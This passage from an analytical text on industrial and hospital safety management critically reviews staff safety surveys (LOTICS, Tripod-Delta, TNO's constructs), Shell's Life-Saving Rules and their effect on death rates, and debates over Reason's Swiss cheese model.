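A questionnaire written for one kind of department might do better. In *Assessing system failures in operating rooms and intensive care units*, Van Beuzekom, Akerboom and Boer (2007) describe how they developed one, the Leiden Operating Theatre and Intensive Care Safety scale (LOTICS). They started with 50 things that could go wrong in these units, wrote questions about the causes, and kept the questions that formed consistent groups in the answers of 330 staff. The resulting scale had 51 questions on eleven types, with reliabilities for individuals of 0.75 to 0.88.

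The staff worked in two operating departments and two intensive care units. Scores differed significantly between the four units on eight of the eleven types. Differences between units accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores for communication, but only about 2% for procedures. The communication figure is well above any from the thirteen departments, which may be partly because the questions suited the work better. But the four units also employed different professions, and van Beuzekom and her co-authors noted that anaesthesia nurses in one operating department and nurses in one intensive care unit accounted for most of the differences.

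A larger survey, *Perception of patient safety differs by clinical area and disciplines* (Van Beuzekom, Boer and colleagues, 2012), collected answers from 768 staff in four Dutch university hospitals. It confirmed that answers differ by profession, with significant differences on all twelve types in that version of the questionnaire. The table gives the percentage of favourable answers from three groups who work in operating rooms.

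| | Surgeons | Theatre nurses | Anaesthesia nurse-technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 68% | 37% | 30% |
| Housekeeping | 92% | 59% | 33% |
| Team instruction | 98% | 71% | 54% |
| Equipment | 72% | 72% | 69% |

Only 26 surgeons took part, so their figures are rough. Still, the three groups nearly agree about equipment, which they can all see, and disagree widely about communication and instructions. Surgeons give many of the instructions and may not notice when someone doesn't receive them.

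These differences can distort a department's score. Suppose 40 people from one operating department answer the questions on housekeeping. Based on the figures in the table, about 48% of their answers would be favourable if 30 were technicians and 10 were surgeons. If those numbers were reversed, it would be about 77%, even though conditions in the department were the same. A hospital that compares departments, or one department over time, should therefore compare each profession separately, even though this leaves fewer respondents in each group.

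Differences between professions can also show where to look for specific problems. Anaesthetists, technicians and recovery nurses stood out in their scores on communication and team instructions. Van Beuzekom reports that interviews traced the problem to missing information, which left people unsure who was responsible for what. One operating department then introduced a standard protocol for handing over patients.

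None of this shows that the scores are related to errors. In the 2007 study, van Beuzekom and colleagues asked staff how often errors, near misses and incidents occurred in their department. The answers correlated only weakly with the scores on the eleven types, at most 0.28, and six of the eleven correlations were not significant. If the coding was as the researchers describe it, staff who rated their working conditions more favourably perceived slightly more errors, the opposite of what would be expected.

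The researchers had predicted no significant relation. They argued that staff in a unit with good conditions make fewer errors but are more ready to recognize and report them, so the two effects obscure each other. This explanation is plausible, and other hospital research supports it, but it makes almost any correlation with perceived errors compatible with the theory. A proper test needs an error count that does not depend on the staff's willingness to report, such as one made by outside reviewers who read a sample of patient records. The researchers wrote that the predictive validity of LOTICS still needed study.

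Staff proposed more safety improvements in areas where they had given poor scores, an average of 10.1 compared with 3.2 in areas with good scores. The same people provided both the scores and the proposals, so this mainly shows that they were consistent.

Van Beuzekom and colleagues later tried out a repair plan in an operating department and had the same difficulty in counting errors. Staff thought that incidents had become less common, but the number they reported rose from 250 in the year before the plan to 629 in the year after. The new reporting system probably explains most of the increase.

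The fall in the share of technical causes, from 8.8% to 3.7%, is also weaker evidence than it seems. The number of technical causes hardly changed, from 22 out of 250 to 23 out of 629, and the share fell because staff reported many more problems of other kinds. Technical problems may still have become less common if staff had also become more willing to report them, but the reports alone cannot confirm this.

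Training, one of the plan's three targets, did not improve significantly compared with the other hospital. Van Beuzekom and colleagues suggested that they might have treated only a symptom. They had taught everyone to use the equipment, but the questions on training also covered things such as coaching new staff and supervising trainees. This result counts slightly in favour of the questionnaire, since running a training programme was not enough to raise the score.

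## Company surveys in France, the Netherlands and Germany

### Safety on paper and safety at work

In 2006 Julien Cambon and Franck Guarnieri of the École des Mines de Paris, together with Groeneweg, proposed separately measuring two kinds of performance in safety management systems, the policies, procedures and responsibilities through which companies manage safety. "Structural" performance is the written system's compliance with safety management standards. "Operational" performance is how far the system has become part of people's work and improved their working conditions. For example, a company can have a complete training programme in its files and still have badly trained staff. Cambon and colleagues considered operational performance more important for safety.

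The distinction had become more important since the Piper Alpha inquiry, which recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case (a documented argument that an installation is safe) to the British authorities. According to *Introducing the Extended Safety Fractal* (Accou and Reniers, 2020), this launched the idea of a safety management system that outsiders could audit, and many high-risk industries later made such systems mandatory. Critics complain that the systems have become bureaucratic and detached from companies' main activities, and one concluded that most regulators cannot assess whether a company's system is effective. Accou and Reniers call that a bold statement and note that most of the critics want to keep the systems and improve them.

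Cambon and colleagues thought none of the usual ways of judging a safety management system assessed both its documentation and how it works in practice. Accident counts assess neither. Audits against a standard mostly examine documents and can give a "facade" of performance. A third approach, which includes the International Safety Rating System, relies on interviews about each management process but puts little weight on the documents.

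They therefore planned to audit the paperwork and look for a separate method to assess practice. They compared 21 methods on criteria such as coverage, cost, the expertise required and how well others had validated them, and chose Tripod-Delta. Groeneweg had an interest in that choice, and the 2006 paper omits the other 20 methods' results, so readers cannot tell how close the choice was.

### Two instruments for fourteen processes

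The instrument for paperwork has 230 indicators, which an auditor checks by reading documents and interviewing staff. For example, the auditor checks whether the company has a safety policy and whether it is dated, updated and signed by top management. The instrument for practice has 90 indicators, and the evidence for them comes from employees' answers to a Tripod-Delta survey. The indicators on safety policy include whether managers are really committed to it and give it enough money, staff and time, and whether employees know and understand it.

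Both instruments cover the same 14 management processes, including safety policy, training, emergency preparedness and accident analysis. Each process can therefore have one score for how it is set out on paper and one for how it is carried out in practice.

To get the practice scores, Cambon and colleagues had to link the Tripod-Delta questions, which are grouped by general failure type, to the 14 processes. This was easy for training, which appears in both lists, but questions about organization were spread over several processes, such as safety policy, objectives and the roles of employees. The researchers judged about 900 of the 1,500 questions in the database to be good or very good indicators. They give this as about 70%, but it is 60%. More than 300 questions concern managing safety in everyday activities. Auditors had called this the hardest and most time-consuming process to evaluate,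 so employees' answers may be especially useful there.

The 900 questions average ten for each of the 90 indicators, but a full Tripod-Delta questionnaire has only 220 questions. If a company drew them from the whole database in the usual way, about 132 would be among the 900, or one or two per indicator. If each of these counted towards one process, about 44 would concern everyday activities and the other 13 processes would have about seven each. That may be enough for a rough score on each process, but not for a separate judgement on each indicator. To judge each indicator separately, a company would have to choose its questions for that purpose.

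### Reading the gap

Cambon and colleagues plot the two scores for each process on one chart, on a scale from 0 to 100. The chart can show processes that the company has not properly written down, processes that have little effect on daily work, and large differences between the two scores.

Suppose a plant scores 85 on paper and 40 in practice for emergency preparedness. It may have an up-to-date plan that half the night shift has never seen. Writing a better plan would do little good, and the managers should probably start with drills. If the scores were reversed, experienced workers might know what to do although nobody had written it down. The plant would be in less immediate danger, but it could lose this knowledge when those workers retired.

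A gap of 45 points is hard to interpret, however, because the two scores measure different things. The paper score depends on how much the standard requires, and the practice score depends on how difficult the employees' questions are. If similar plants typically score 80 on paper and 45 in practice, their gap is 35 points, and this plant's is only 10 points wider. Cambon and colleagues could not make this comparison in 2006 because they were still trying out the paper instrument at two French plants and the practice instrument at one.

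They had not yet combined the scores for any real company either. The chart in their paper shows an invented, "virtual" system, where the widest gaps include those for safety objectives and everyday activities. The paper explains how a company could find a gap between its written procedures and its practice, but it contains no evidence that such gaps are large or related to accidents.

### The Michelin plant at Joué-lès-Tours

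*Erreurs humaines et défaillances organisationnelles* (Guarnieri and Cambon, 2010) reports results from a plant run by the tyre maker Michelin at Joué-lès-Tours. This was the first trial of Tripod-Delta in France, so the plant was presumably the one where the practice instrument was being tested in 2006. The article covers only the employee survey and gives no scores for the plant's paperwork.

The plant's safety record was slightly worse than that of Michelin's other French sites. Its managers invited all of the more than 1,500 people who worked there to take part, including temporary staff and resident contractors. The project team chose questions from the database, reworded them in the company's vocabulary and added new ones. Supervisors then handed out the questionnaires to their teams. This may have helped to explain the survey, but it may also have made some employees reluctant to criticize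 their supervisors.

About 66% responded within the four weeks allowed. In some workshops the rate was 90% or more, but it was only 33% in workshop 2 and 39% among the contractors.

Compared with foreign plants, the site did well on maintenance, but its housekeeping needed improvement. The article describes the foreign plants as in the same industry, but its chart caption refers to different sectors, which would make the comparison much less informative.

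The more specific findings were probably more useful to the managers. In some workshops, instructions were lost at shift changes. Departments coordinated their tasks badly, and supervisors did not always consider workers' experience when assigning work. The survey also revealed problems that the management team had not known about. Guarnieri and Cambon considered the discussions with managers crucial for identifying the causes of the problems. The plant used the results in its 2007 safety plan, and Muriel Jorigny, its head of environment and prevention, said that this plan took a much broader view of safety than earlier ones.

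Guarnieri and Cambon also compared the workshops' scores with their average accident rates for 2003 to 2005, and found that the scores were consistent with the rates for most workshops. Workshops 2, 3 and 6 had poor scores and the highest accident rates, while Workshop 8 had a good score and the lowest rate. If there were eight workshops, the chance of picking the three with the highest rates at random would be 1 in 56, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

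Workshop 1 was an exception, with a good score and a high average accident rate. Its rate was very high in 2003 but later improved, so the score may have reflected its more recent condition. This is plausible, but the researchers checked the yearly figures because the result did not fit. They should check every workshop the same way, since some of the matches might disappear if only the 2005 rates counted.

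This is more informative than the comparison of two Shell platforms, but the accidents came before the survey and may have influenced the answers. Workshops 2, 3 and 6 may also do more dangerous work. In workshop 2, two-thirds of the employees did not respond, and their views may have differed from those of the employees who did.

The article appeared in early 2010, when the plant should already have had complete accident figures for 2007 and 2008. Those would have allowed a test of predictive validity, but the article includes only earlier figures. To be useful, the survey would also have to predict accidents better than a forecast that repeated the previous year's rate.

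### A broader survey from the same tradition

*Assessing the statistical properties and underlying model structure of fifteen safety constructs* (Van Kampen, Van der Beek and colleagues, 2017) describes a newer employee survey from the Dutch research organization TNO. Groeneweg was one of the paper's five authors. The survey develops the same idea as Tripod-Delta, though it is not formally a new edition. Van Kampen and colleagues wrote roughly 300 questions, in groups that are each meant to measure one "construct", such as training or the quality of equipment. A company can choose which of the 38 constructs to include.

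The 2006 French paper has been cited as showing that Tripod-Delta provides insight that an audit does not. This overstates the paper's evidence, because its only example comparing Tripod-Delta scores with audit scores was invented.

According to van Kampen and colleagues, most safety surveys focus on safety measures and neglect ordinary operations. For instance, they cover communication about safety but not communication in general, although any important message that gets lost can contribute to an accident. Tripod-Delta had already addressed this by asking about problems such as cancelled meetings. The new survey covers planning, staffing and equipment as well as motivation, such as whether managers set a good example and whether colleagues help each other to work safely. The researchers also expected fixing weaknesses in ordinary operations to make a company more efficient.

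Employees also choose one of five answers, usually from "never" to "always", instead of answering yes or no. The researchers' first version had used degrees of agreement, like the Dutch hospital questionnaire. They switched to asking how often something happened or to what extent because people tend to agree with statements whatever their content, not because of any problem they had found with yes/no questions. They also added a "do not know" option so that people who could not answer would not choose something in the middle.

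A frequency scale can distinguish a crew that lacked the right tools once from one that lacks them every week, whereas both would answer "yes" if asked only whether this had happened. But "regularly" is as open to interpretation as "often" was in the hospital questionnaire, and many of the new questions ask for a judgement, such as whether activities are well coordinated. The survey therefore gives up part of what Tripod-Delta's developers had tried to achieve with factual questions.

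### Fifteen constructs, twelve factors

Van Kampen and colleagues tested 15 of the constructs in five projects between 2013 and 2015. All the companies had asked TNO to assess their safety and already had active safety programmes.

| Business | Language | People in the analysis | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy transport | Dutch | 1,269 | 65% |
| Energy transport, same parent company | German | 235 | 84% |
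| Specialty chemicals | Dutch | 706 | 73% |
| Chemical processing | Dutch | 166 | 73% |
| Equipment maintenance | Dutch | 92 | 69% |

The total of 2,468 excludes 482 people, about 16% of those who responded, most or all of whom had skipped too many questions.

The researchers used factor analysis, which identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. If employees who rate training highly on one question also do so on the other training questions, but don't necessarily rate the equipment highly, then training and equipment are separate factors. The researchers first split the largest project at random into two halves and derived the groups from its answers. Then they tested whether the same grouping fitted the other projects.

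The researchers had expected 15 factors and found 12. Employees did not distinguish between managers who gave safety priority, those who were consistent and those who set a good example, so these three constructs merged into a single leadership factor. In one half of the data, work planning and staff availability also merged.

The researchers then checked how well different models fitted the answers, using an index on which 1 is a perfect fit and values above about 0.90 are acceptable. A model with one factor, such as a generally good or bad opinion of safety, scored between 0.40 and 0.59. Models with up to 12 factors scored between 0.86 and 0.95. The best version, which also grouped the leadership and planning constructs under broader headings, scored between 0.90 and 0.95 wherever the researchers could test it.

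This is encouraging after the Dutch hospitals, where departments' scores on different types tended to rise and fall together. At least in these five projects, employees were not just rating everything according to one overall impression. But the analysis compared individuals, and types that are distinct at that level can still rise and fall together when a company averages the scores by department. Van Kampen and colleagues did not test whether the survey could detect differences between departments.

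The questionnaire's layout may also have made the factors look more distinct. Questions were grouped by theme, and those in each group completed the same opening phrase, such as "My managers". People may answer neighbouring questions alike because they are thinking about the same thing or answering quickly. The researchers acknowledged that such grouping improves reliability and that its effect on validity was still unknown.

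The researchers dropped 16 of the 81 questions because the answers did not fit the factors well enough. One was about whether procedures conflict, which is also the subject of a typical Tripod-Delta question, and another was about whether managers overlook violations when it is very busy. Dropping such questions makes a scale more consistent, but a question that fits poorly with the others can still help identify a serious danger. A manager may care about safety, set a good example and keep promises in quiet weeks, yet overlook violations when production falls behind. Ideally, the researchers would have checked whether answers to the question about busy periods were related to accidents before dropping it.

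They did not make that check for any question. They wrote that they had presumed the link between the constructs and safety outcomes from existing literature, and that testing it would require many organizations. Five would have been too few, because the correlation between survey scores and accident rates would have had to be about 0.88 or stronger to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

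### Do staff surveys forecast injuries?

Much more evidence is available on safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much safety matters to management, based on the policies and practices they see at work. A climate survey might include a question about whether managers take safety seriously, while Tripod-Delta includes one about whether the telephone directory was wrong. Climate results are therefore only indirect evidence about Tripod-Delta, but they are more relevant to van Kampen and colleagues' survey, which includes both kinds of question.

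Van Kampen and colleagues summarize three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, on whether workplaces or workers with better climate scores have fewer accidents. Clarke (2006) found a small relationship across 28 studies, though its size depended on the studies' design. Nahrgang and two colleagues (2007) found a small but statistically significant relationship across 24 studies. In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley and colleagues found a modest relationship. They also found that knowledge of safety and motivation had the strongest relationships with safe behaviour, followed closely by climate.

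In 2010 the psychologist Dov Zohar concluded from such studies that climate was a robust predictor of safety across industries and countries. This is consistent with the small effects, because a relationship can appear in many studies and still be too weak to predict much about any particular workplace.

The table shows what weak relationships mean in practice. The correlations are illustrative, chosen because psychologists usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

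| Strength of the correlation between score and injury rate | Chance that the better-scoring of two workplaces has the lower injury rate | Workplaces needed for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 783 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 85 |

A manager who used such scores to decide which of two sites was more dangerous would be right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. A large company could still benefit from using them to choose which 20 of its 200 sites to inspect first.

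Part of the weakness comes from the injury counts. Suppose workplaces average two injuries a year, and their true long-run averages differ with a standard deviation of one. Yearly counts would vary so much by chance that even a perfect measure of risk would correlate with them at only about 0.58. A survey that correlated with true risk at 0.35 would correlate with a single year's injuries at just 0.2. Counting injuries over five years would raise the maximum correlation from 0.58 to about 0.85, but by then a workplace might have new managers, new equipment and a different climate.

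Beus and colleagues (2010) point out in *Safety Climate and Injuries* that many studies compared climate scores with injuries that had happened before the survey, as at Michelin. Clarke had separated these studies from ones that counted injuries after the survey. The size of the relationship depended on the design, so an average over both kinds is a poor estimate of how well climate scores predict injuries.

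Counting earlier injuries can weaken the correlation as well as inflate it. Managers may respond to an accident with visible improvements, which would give the workplace with the worst record a good score. People who left because of an injury do not answer the survey. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of building workers in Ethiopia, lists their absence among its limitations, along with the possibility that injuries had changed workers' views of the safety climate.

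Surveys taken before the injuries avoid most of these problems, but managers may act on the results. If they repair the worst weaknesses, the sites with the worst scores may end up with fewer injuries than the survey seemed to predict. Tripod-Delta is meant to prevent injuries in this way, so a successful programme could make its own scores look like poor forecasts. Researchers could avoid this by withholding the results from managers until they had counted the injuries, but that would be hard to justify if employees had reported something dangerous. A more acceptable compromise would be to act on urgent defects everywhere and draw lots to decide which sites receive the rest of their results first.

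Researchers also disagree about whether surveys should use the same questions in every industry or questions written for a single industry, so the meta-analysis *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes* (2019) compared the two types. Tripod-Delta's developers had chosen industry-specific questions for full surveys, while van Kampen and colleagues wrote general ones that could be used at both a chemical plant and a drilling rig.

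Tripod-Delta might forecast injuries better than climate surveys do, because its factual questions should depend less on whether employees like their managers. It might also do worse, since a cancelled meeting seems further removed from an injury than a manager who ignores unsafe work. A company with about 200 comparable sites could test this by giving both questionnaires to the same employees and counting injuries over the next few years. Including each site's previous injury rate in the analysis would show whether either questionnaire adds anything to what the company already knows.

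## Shell's later safety rules and the dispute over distant causes

After Tripod, Shell focused again on the people at the work site. Rule violations were a common immediate cause of accidents, and some violators were senior, as Hudson recalls. The company sponsored research on why staff break rules and then a programme to change its safety culture. In 2009 it introduced twelve rules with penalties for breaking them. Groeneweg, who had helped develop Tripod, defended these rules in print. By then several researchers were criticising the model on which Tripod is based.

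### Why staff break rules

The researchers questioned 95 staff at all levels in the British and Dutch sectors of the North Sea. Staff admitted to breaking rules as often in interviews as in postal questionnaires, so being interviewed does not seem to have made them more guarded. Only 22% were what Hudson called "sheep", who neither broke rules nor accepted rule-breaking. Another 30% were "wolves", who did both.

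Four things best predicted rule-breaking: poor planning of the work, opportunities to take short cuts, an expectation that the job would require bending the rules, and confidence in being able to do the job without following procedures slavishly. Together they accounted for about 58% of the variation between people. The whole model accounted for 64%, with attitudes adding less than one percentage point.

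This supports Tripod's view that managers create many of the conditions for unsafe acts, since managers are responsible for planning. But the model seems to have had about 20 factors, and 20 meaningless factors would explain about 21% of the variation among 95 people by chance. The study is also stronger evidence that planning matters than that attitudes don't, because attitudes were added to the model after expectations and intentions and could explain only the remaining variation.

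Shell turned the results into a "Violation Manual". According to Hudson, it attracted considerable interest but had no further effect on behaviour.

### Hearts and Minds

Shell's next programme, Hearts and Minds, ran from 1998 to 2005. Hudson explained the thinking behind such work in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*. Companies have to keep checking that people follow management systems designed on paper, whereas in a safety culture people do what is necessary because they want to. Hudson described five stages of culture, from pathological through reactive, calculative and proactive to generative.

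The programme consisted mainly of brochures for small-group sessions that local supervisors or safety staff could lead without outside help. In one to three hours, a group compared its present way of working with a better one and looked for ways to close the gap. One tool was a flowchart that classified a violation as an organizational issue if the person did not know the rule, believed the job was impossible without breaking it, or meant to help the company. A violation was a personal issue only if the person broke the rule for their own benefit or without caring about the consequences.

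The evidence that Hearts and Minds reduces accidents is thin. Hudson's slides headed "Does Hearts and Minds work?" show the accident rate of only one company, SIAEC, from 2003 to 2011. A survey based partly on the programme had rated the Dutch helicopter squadron highly in two areas that were among the causes of its accident. Shell stopped working on the programme after 2005 and gave it to the Energy Institute.

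### Twelve rules with penalties

At the end of 2008 Shell's leaders, including the chief executive, Jeroen van der Veer, were worried about the number of people dying at work. Groeneweg and van Dijk (van Dijk worked for Shell) report that researchers then went back to more than 300 fatal accidents from 1995 to 2006, which investigators had already analysed with Tripod Beta. This time they set the latent failures aside and asked which behaviour had removed the last barrier between the victim and death. They found fifteen common behaviours and turned them into twelve Life-Saving Rules.

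The table shows how the breaches that Shell recorded from July 2009 to December 2010 were distributed.

| Rule | Share of recorded breaches |
|---|---|
| Do not use a phone or exceed the speed limit while driving | 29.2% |
| Wear a seat belt | 17.8% |
| Protect yourself against falls when working at height | 15.2% |
| Follow the prescribed journey plan | 10.4% |
| Have a valid work permit when required | 8.9% |
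| No alcohol or drugs while working or driving | 8.5% |
| Do not smoke outside designated areas | 3.4% |
| Verify the isolation of equipment before work begins | 2.1% |
| Do not walk under a suspended load | 1.5% |
| Get authorization before entering a confined space | 1.4% |
| Get authorization before disabling safety-critical equipment | 1.0% |
| Test for gas when required | 0.7% |

Shell briefed nearly 500,000 employees and contractors in three months, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2009. An employee who knowingly broke one faced anything from a verbal warning to dismissal, and a contractor could lose the right to work for Shell. Before imposing a penalty, managers had to investigate and hear the person's side. The rules applied even where nobody saw any danger, so drivers could not unfasten their seat belt while still parking. Shell imposed relatively few penalties, but stories about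 them spread through the company.

The case for strictness rested on the same 300 accidents. Most of the people who broke rules had done so unintentionally, because of the situation, or because they believed they were helping the company. If Shell made it clear that breaking these rules did not help the company, it would remove one of the main motives. This should work on a driver who speeds to deliver on time, but it does less for a worker who cannot do the job any other way.

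### Did the rules save lives?

Groeneweg and van Dijk report that deaths fell from an average of 31 a year in 2004–2008 to 16 in 2009–2010. They call this encouraging but say it is too early to judge the long-term effects. Shell's *Social data* gives the yearly figures.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 51 | 6.8 |
| 2003 | 45 | 6.1 |
| 2004 | 31 | 4.6 |
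| 2005 | 34 | 5.0 |
| 2006 | 37 | 5.6 |
| 2007 | 21 | 3.1 |
| 2008 | 26 | 3.4 |
| 2009 | 20 | 2.3 |
| 2010 | 12 | 1.56 |
| 2011 | 6 | 0.96 |

The death rate had already halved between 2002 and 2008, a fall of about 11% a year. If it had kept falling at that pace, Shell would have had about 47 deaths in 2009 and 2010 combined, given the hours worked, but it had 32. The earlier trend accounts for roughly half of the improvement that Groeneweg and van Dijk report. From 2009 through 2011, the same trend would have led to about 62 deaths, but Shell had 38, so something besides the trend probably helped.

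The rules may not have been the cause, since they were in force for only half of 2009. Shell reported that eight of that year's 20 deaths occurred in one helicopter accident, three in assaults or other security incidents, one in the crash of a commercial airliner and one during an attempted theft. The rules could hardly have prevented any of these 13 deaths. Only two of the 20 resulted from industrial accidents. A better test would compare deaths of the kinds the rules cover before and after July 2009, but the yearly totals do not separate these deaths from others.

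Shell was also working on road safety in other ways. It later reported that it had installed more than 31,000 devices that monitor driving since 2005. Shell's *Personal, process and transport safety* describes a significant decline in fatal road accidents after the company introduced its first global driver safety programmes in 2008. Those programmes began a year before the Life-Saving Rules, and both were meant to change how people drive, so nobody can separate their effects by looking at the totals.

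Injuries fell too, but they are easier to reclassify. Hudson writes that a considerable part of an earlier fall in lost-time injuries at one company came from moving injured people to restricted work. Managers cannot reclassify deaths this way, so deaths are the more trustworthy measure, even though there are fewer of them. The trade journal JPT later cited a 75% reduction in deaths as a sign of the rules' success, but that figure includes the decline that would have happened without them.

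The death rate rose to 1.3 in 2012, fell to 0.4 by 2017 and returned to 1.3 in 2019, when seven people died. In *Managing safety*, published after 2019, Shell acknowledged that the vast majority of recent deaths had no link to a breach of the rules. Perhaps the rules had largely eliminated the deaths they were aimed at, or perhaps many deaths had never been of that kind. Either way, stricter enforcement would have prevented few of the remaining deaths at Shell. The wider industry may have had more to gain from enforcement. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers' (IOGP) *Life-Saving Rules* counts 376 deaths between 2008 and 2017 that might have been prevented by following one of the association's rules.

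In 2020 Shell began to change its approach. Shell's *Our approach to safety* attributes most of the deaths of the previous five years to interactions between people, culture, equipment and work systems. Nobody died in an accident at Shell in 2020, for the first time, but the pandemic had also reduced high-risk work. In a transcript on the investor site Statementdog, the chief executive, Wael Sawan, reports four deaths in 2025.

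### Should a company enforce rules or repair the organization?

Reason had raised the question in 1997, when he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards errors far from the accident in time and place. Groeneweg and van Dijk took the title of their article from this remark.

They mainly argue that repairing an organization can take years, and people may die in the meantime because somebody did not test for gas or wear a harness. They also point out that not every error has an organizational cause, since anyone can forget something. Investigators who assume otherwise may just move the blame from workers to managers. After the fireworks disaster in the Dutch city of Enschede, for instance, an official commission made more than 150 recommendations, many of them about organization and administration.

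Blaming managers can also discourage a company from sharing what it learns from accidents. According to Hudson, Shell Oil in the United States used the Swiss cheese model only in legally privileged investigations, which a company can keep out of court. Other sites will not learn much from findings that only the lawyers see.

Groeneweg and van Dijk still want to search for latent failures. They recommend rules for the short term and organizational repairs for the long term. They concede that the rules mainly cover personal safety and cannot prevent bad plant design. Their own argument about separate mechanisms implies that fewer deaths from falls and road crashes would be weak evidence about the risk of an explosion.

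The case against penalties is that they can leave in place the conditions that produce violations. For example, a scaffolder may have a harness but nowhere to attach it. The rule requires the scaffolder to stop. If the supervisor accepts the delay, the rule works well and also reveals the missing anchor point. But if the supervisor still expects the scaffold by evening, the company is threatening the person who has the least control over the problem. In the North Sea study, expecting to have to bend rules was among the strongest predictors of breaking them, and a threat of dismissal does not by itself improve the planning behind that expectation. Groeneweg and van Dijk partly agree, saying that only a company with an advanced safety culture can make such rules work.

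Penalties may also discourage reporting. Speeding and phone use made up 29.2% of recorded breaches, and missed gas tests only 0.7%. The difference may be real, since far more people drive than test for gas. But a vehicle monitor can record speeding automatically, whereas a missed gas test may go unrecorded unless somebody reports it. Someone who could lose their job for missing a test has good reason not to report it, and so do sympathetic colleagues.

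None of this proves that Shell's penalties suppressed reports. A company could test for suppression by comparing the breaches that devices detect with those that people report, before and after it introduces penalties. If reports fell sharply while the devices detected as many breaches as before, people would probably be concealing them.

The same fear could spoil a Tripod-Delta survey. A useful question about procedures would be whether the respondent had worked without a valid permit in the past four weeks. Under the Life-Saving Rules, a worker who truthfully answered "yes" would be admitting to something that can lead to dismissal. Even if the survey were anonymous, some respondents could be identified if they explained their answer.

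Shell has since moved some way towards the critics. In 2021 it replaced its twelve rules with the industry association's nine. JPT's *Transition to Industry Life-Saving Rules Embeds Human Performance in Practice* explains that the new rules are worded as statements beginning with "I" to get colleagues talking about what makes a rule difficult to follow. When something goes wrong, leaders are supposed to find out how the circumstances influenced people's behaviour. Shell's current *Safety* page encourages people to speak up "without repercussions". Shell's main reasons for the change also included adding a rule about staying out of the path of moving objects and having the same rules as its suppliers, so the change is not an admission that penalties had failed.

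### Objections to explanations given after an accident

Every organization has latent failures, so investigators can always find some. Groeneweg and van Dijk write that the number found depends less on how serious the organization's problems are than on the resources investigators have for looking. Hudson made a similar point about the inquiry into an air crash at Dryden, Canada.

If investigators find confusing procedures at 18 of 20 platforms that have had a serious accident, the significance of the finding depends on how many platforms without an accident have equally confusing procedures. If 17 of 20 do, the finding means almost nothing, but if only six do, the procedures deserve attention. Investigators cannot tell these cases apart by studying accidents alone, but they can by asking the same questions at all 40 platforms beforehand. The objection is therefore stronger against Tripod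 Beta than against Tripod-Delta.

Hindsight is a related problem, because after an accident a weakness that nobody had thought important can look like an obvious warning. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that hindsight is a source of bias when the purpose is to assign blame, but an advantage when the purpose is prevention, because it reveals things that the people involved could not see. That is a fair point, but hindsight can still lead investigators to repair a weakness that made no difference.

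Hopkins was mainly answering the charge that Reason's model is a row of dominoes. Leveson, who developed CAST, had made this charge repeatedly. She argues in *Safety III* (2020) that the model's layers of cheese are just another way to draw a chain of failures in which each event is necessary and sufficient for the next. Hopkins answers that the failure of one barrier does not make the next one fail. Each failure is necessary for the accident but none is sufficient, so an investigator can say that repairing any one barrier would have prevented the accident.

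Hopkins seems to be right about what Reason meant. But this defence supports Tripod Beta much more than Tripod-Delta, because Hopkins argues that prevention does not require predicting the future. A Tripod-Delta score is taken before an accident, so it has to predict something, if only that sites with worse scores will have more accidents on average. That requires a third, statistical kind of cause, which Hopkins mentions in a footnote. Smoking causes lung cancer in this sense, even though many smokers never get it.

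Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason by arguing that critics have attacked only the simple drawing of 2000, which he made for medical readers, and ignored the earlier versions. One of these included Tripod's general failure types. Another had a separate path by which management decisions weaken barriers without any unsafe act, so the model does not have to end with a worker's mistake. Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that some critics had reputations to make or rival methods to sell. That may be true, and Reason had a consulting business too, but such interests have no bearing on whether the critics are right.

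Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model and said that practical usefulness mattered more. Even its usefulness for communication has limits. Larouzee and Le Coze cite a 2005 study by Perneger of health professionals who were comfortable with the drawing. Only half of them understood that its arrow represented a path towards an accident. Usefulness is also a better defence for a drawing than for a Tripod-Delta profile, because managers spend money according to the profile and researchers can test whether it is right.

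### Objections to a score taken before an accident

Groeneweg and van Dijk quote a more damaging remark by Reason, that latent failures do not distinguish the normal states of a system from the abnormal ones. On this view, only unsafe acts and circumstances close to the accident determine whether it happens. If latent failures were the same everywhere, no survey of them could identify the more dangerous site. But Reason also held that an organization with more latent failures was more likely to have an accident. The two claims are compatible if latent failures affect how often accidents happen but not when. A survey could then help estimate a site's accident risk over several years, but could not predict whether an accident would happen on a particular day.

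Another objection is that separate scores do not show how failures combine. If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million. If poor maintenance makes each of them fail once in ten times, all three fail together once in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often.

Hudson worked on this problem for Shell Aircraft in 1992 and came up with the "rule of three". It covers seven aspects of a flight, such as the crew, the weather and the airfield. A marginal condition counts as orange and an unacceptable one as red, and three oranges count as a red. According to Hudson, crews use up mental capacity coping with each marginal condition, and after three they have so little left that a small surprise can cause an accident.

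If each of the seven aspects is independently orange on 10% of flights, about 2.6% of flights have the dangerous combination of three or more oranges. If marginal conditions become twice as common, so that each aspect is orange on 20% of flights, the combination occurs on about 15% of flights, almost six times as many.

Managers who read a failure state profile one bar at a time could miss a dangerous combination of moderately high scores. For example, one platform might score +2 on procedures and average on everything else, while another scores +1 on hardware, training and incompatible goals. The first has the tallest bar, but by the rule of three the second might be in more danger. Nobody seems to have tested the rule on platforms, and Hudson's slides give only a sketched curve for aircraft. A company could still flag every profile with three or more high bars, but it might have to flag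 a lot of them if scores rise and fall together, as they did in the Dutch hospitals.

Leveson's objection goes further, because it concerns accidents in which no component fails. Leveson argues that software cannot fail in the ordinary sense, since it executes its instructions exactly. Parts that work correctly can still cause an accident through their effects on each other. In a hypothetical example, one control system on a platform closes a valve when it detects low pressure, and another responds to the same signal by starting a pump. The pipe bursts even though both systems follow their specifications.

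After the burst, investigators can reconstruct what happened and ask why nobody had checked the two systems together. Using Tripod Beta, they would probably classify the answer as a design failure. A questionnaire given before the burst would reveal much less, because employees cannot report an interaction that nobody has noticed. They can say whether engineers review how a change affects other equipment, but that measures how carefully the company looks for such dangers rather than how many it has.

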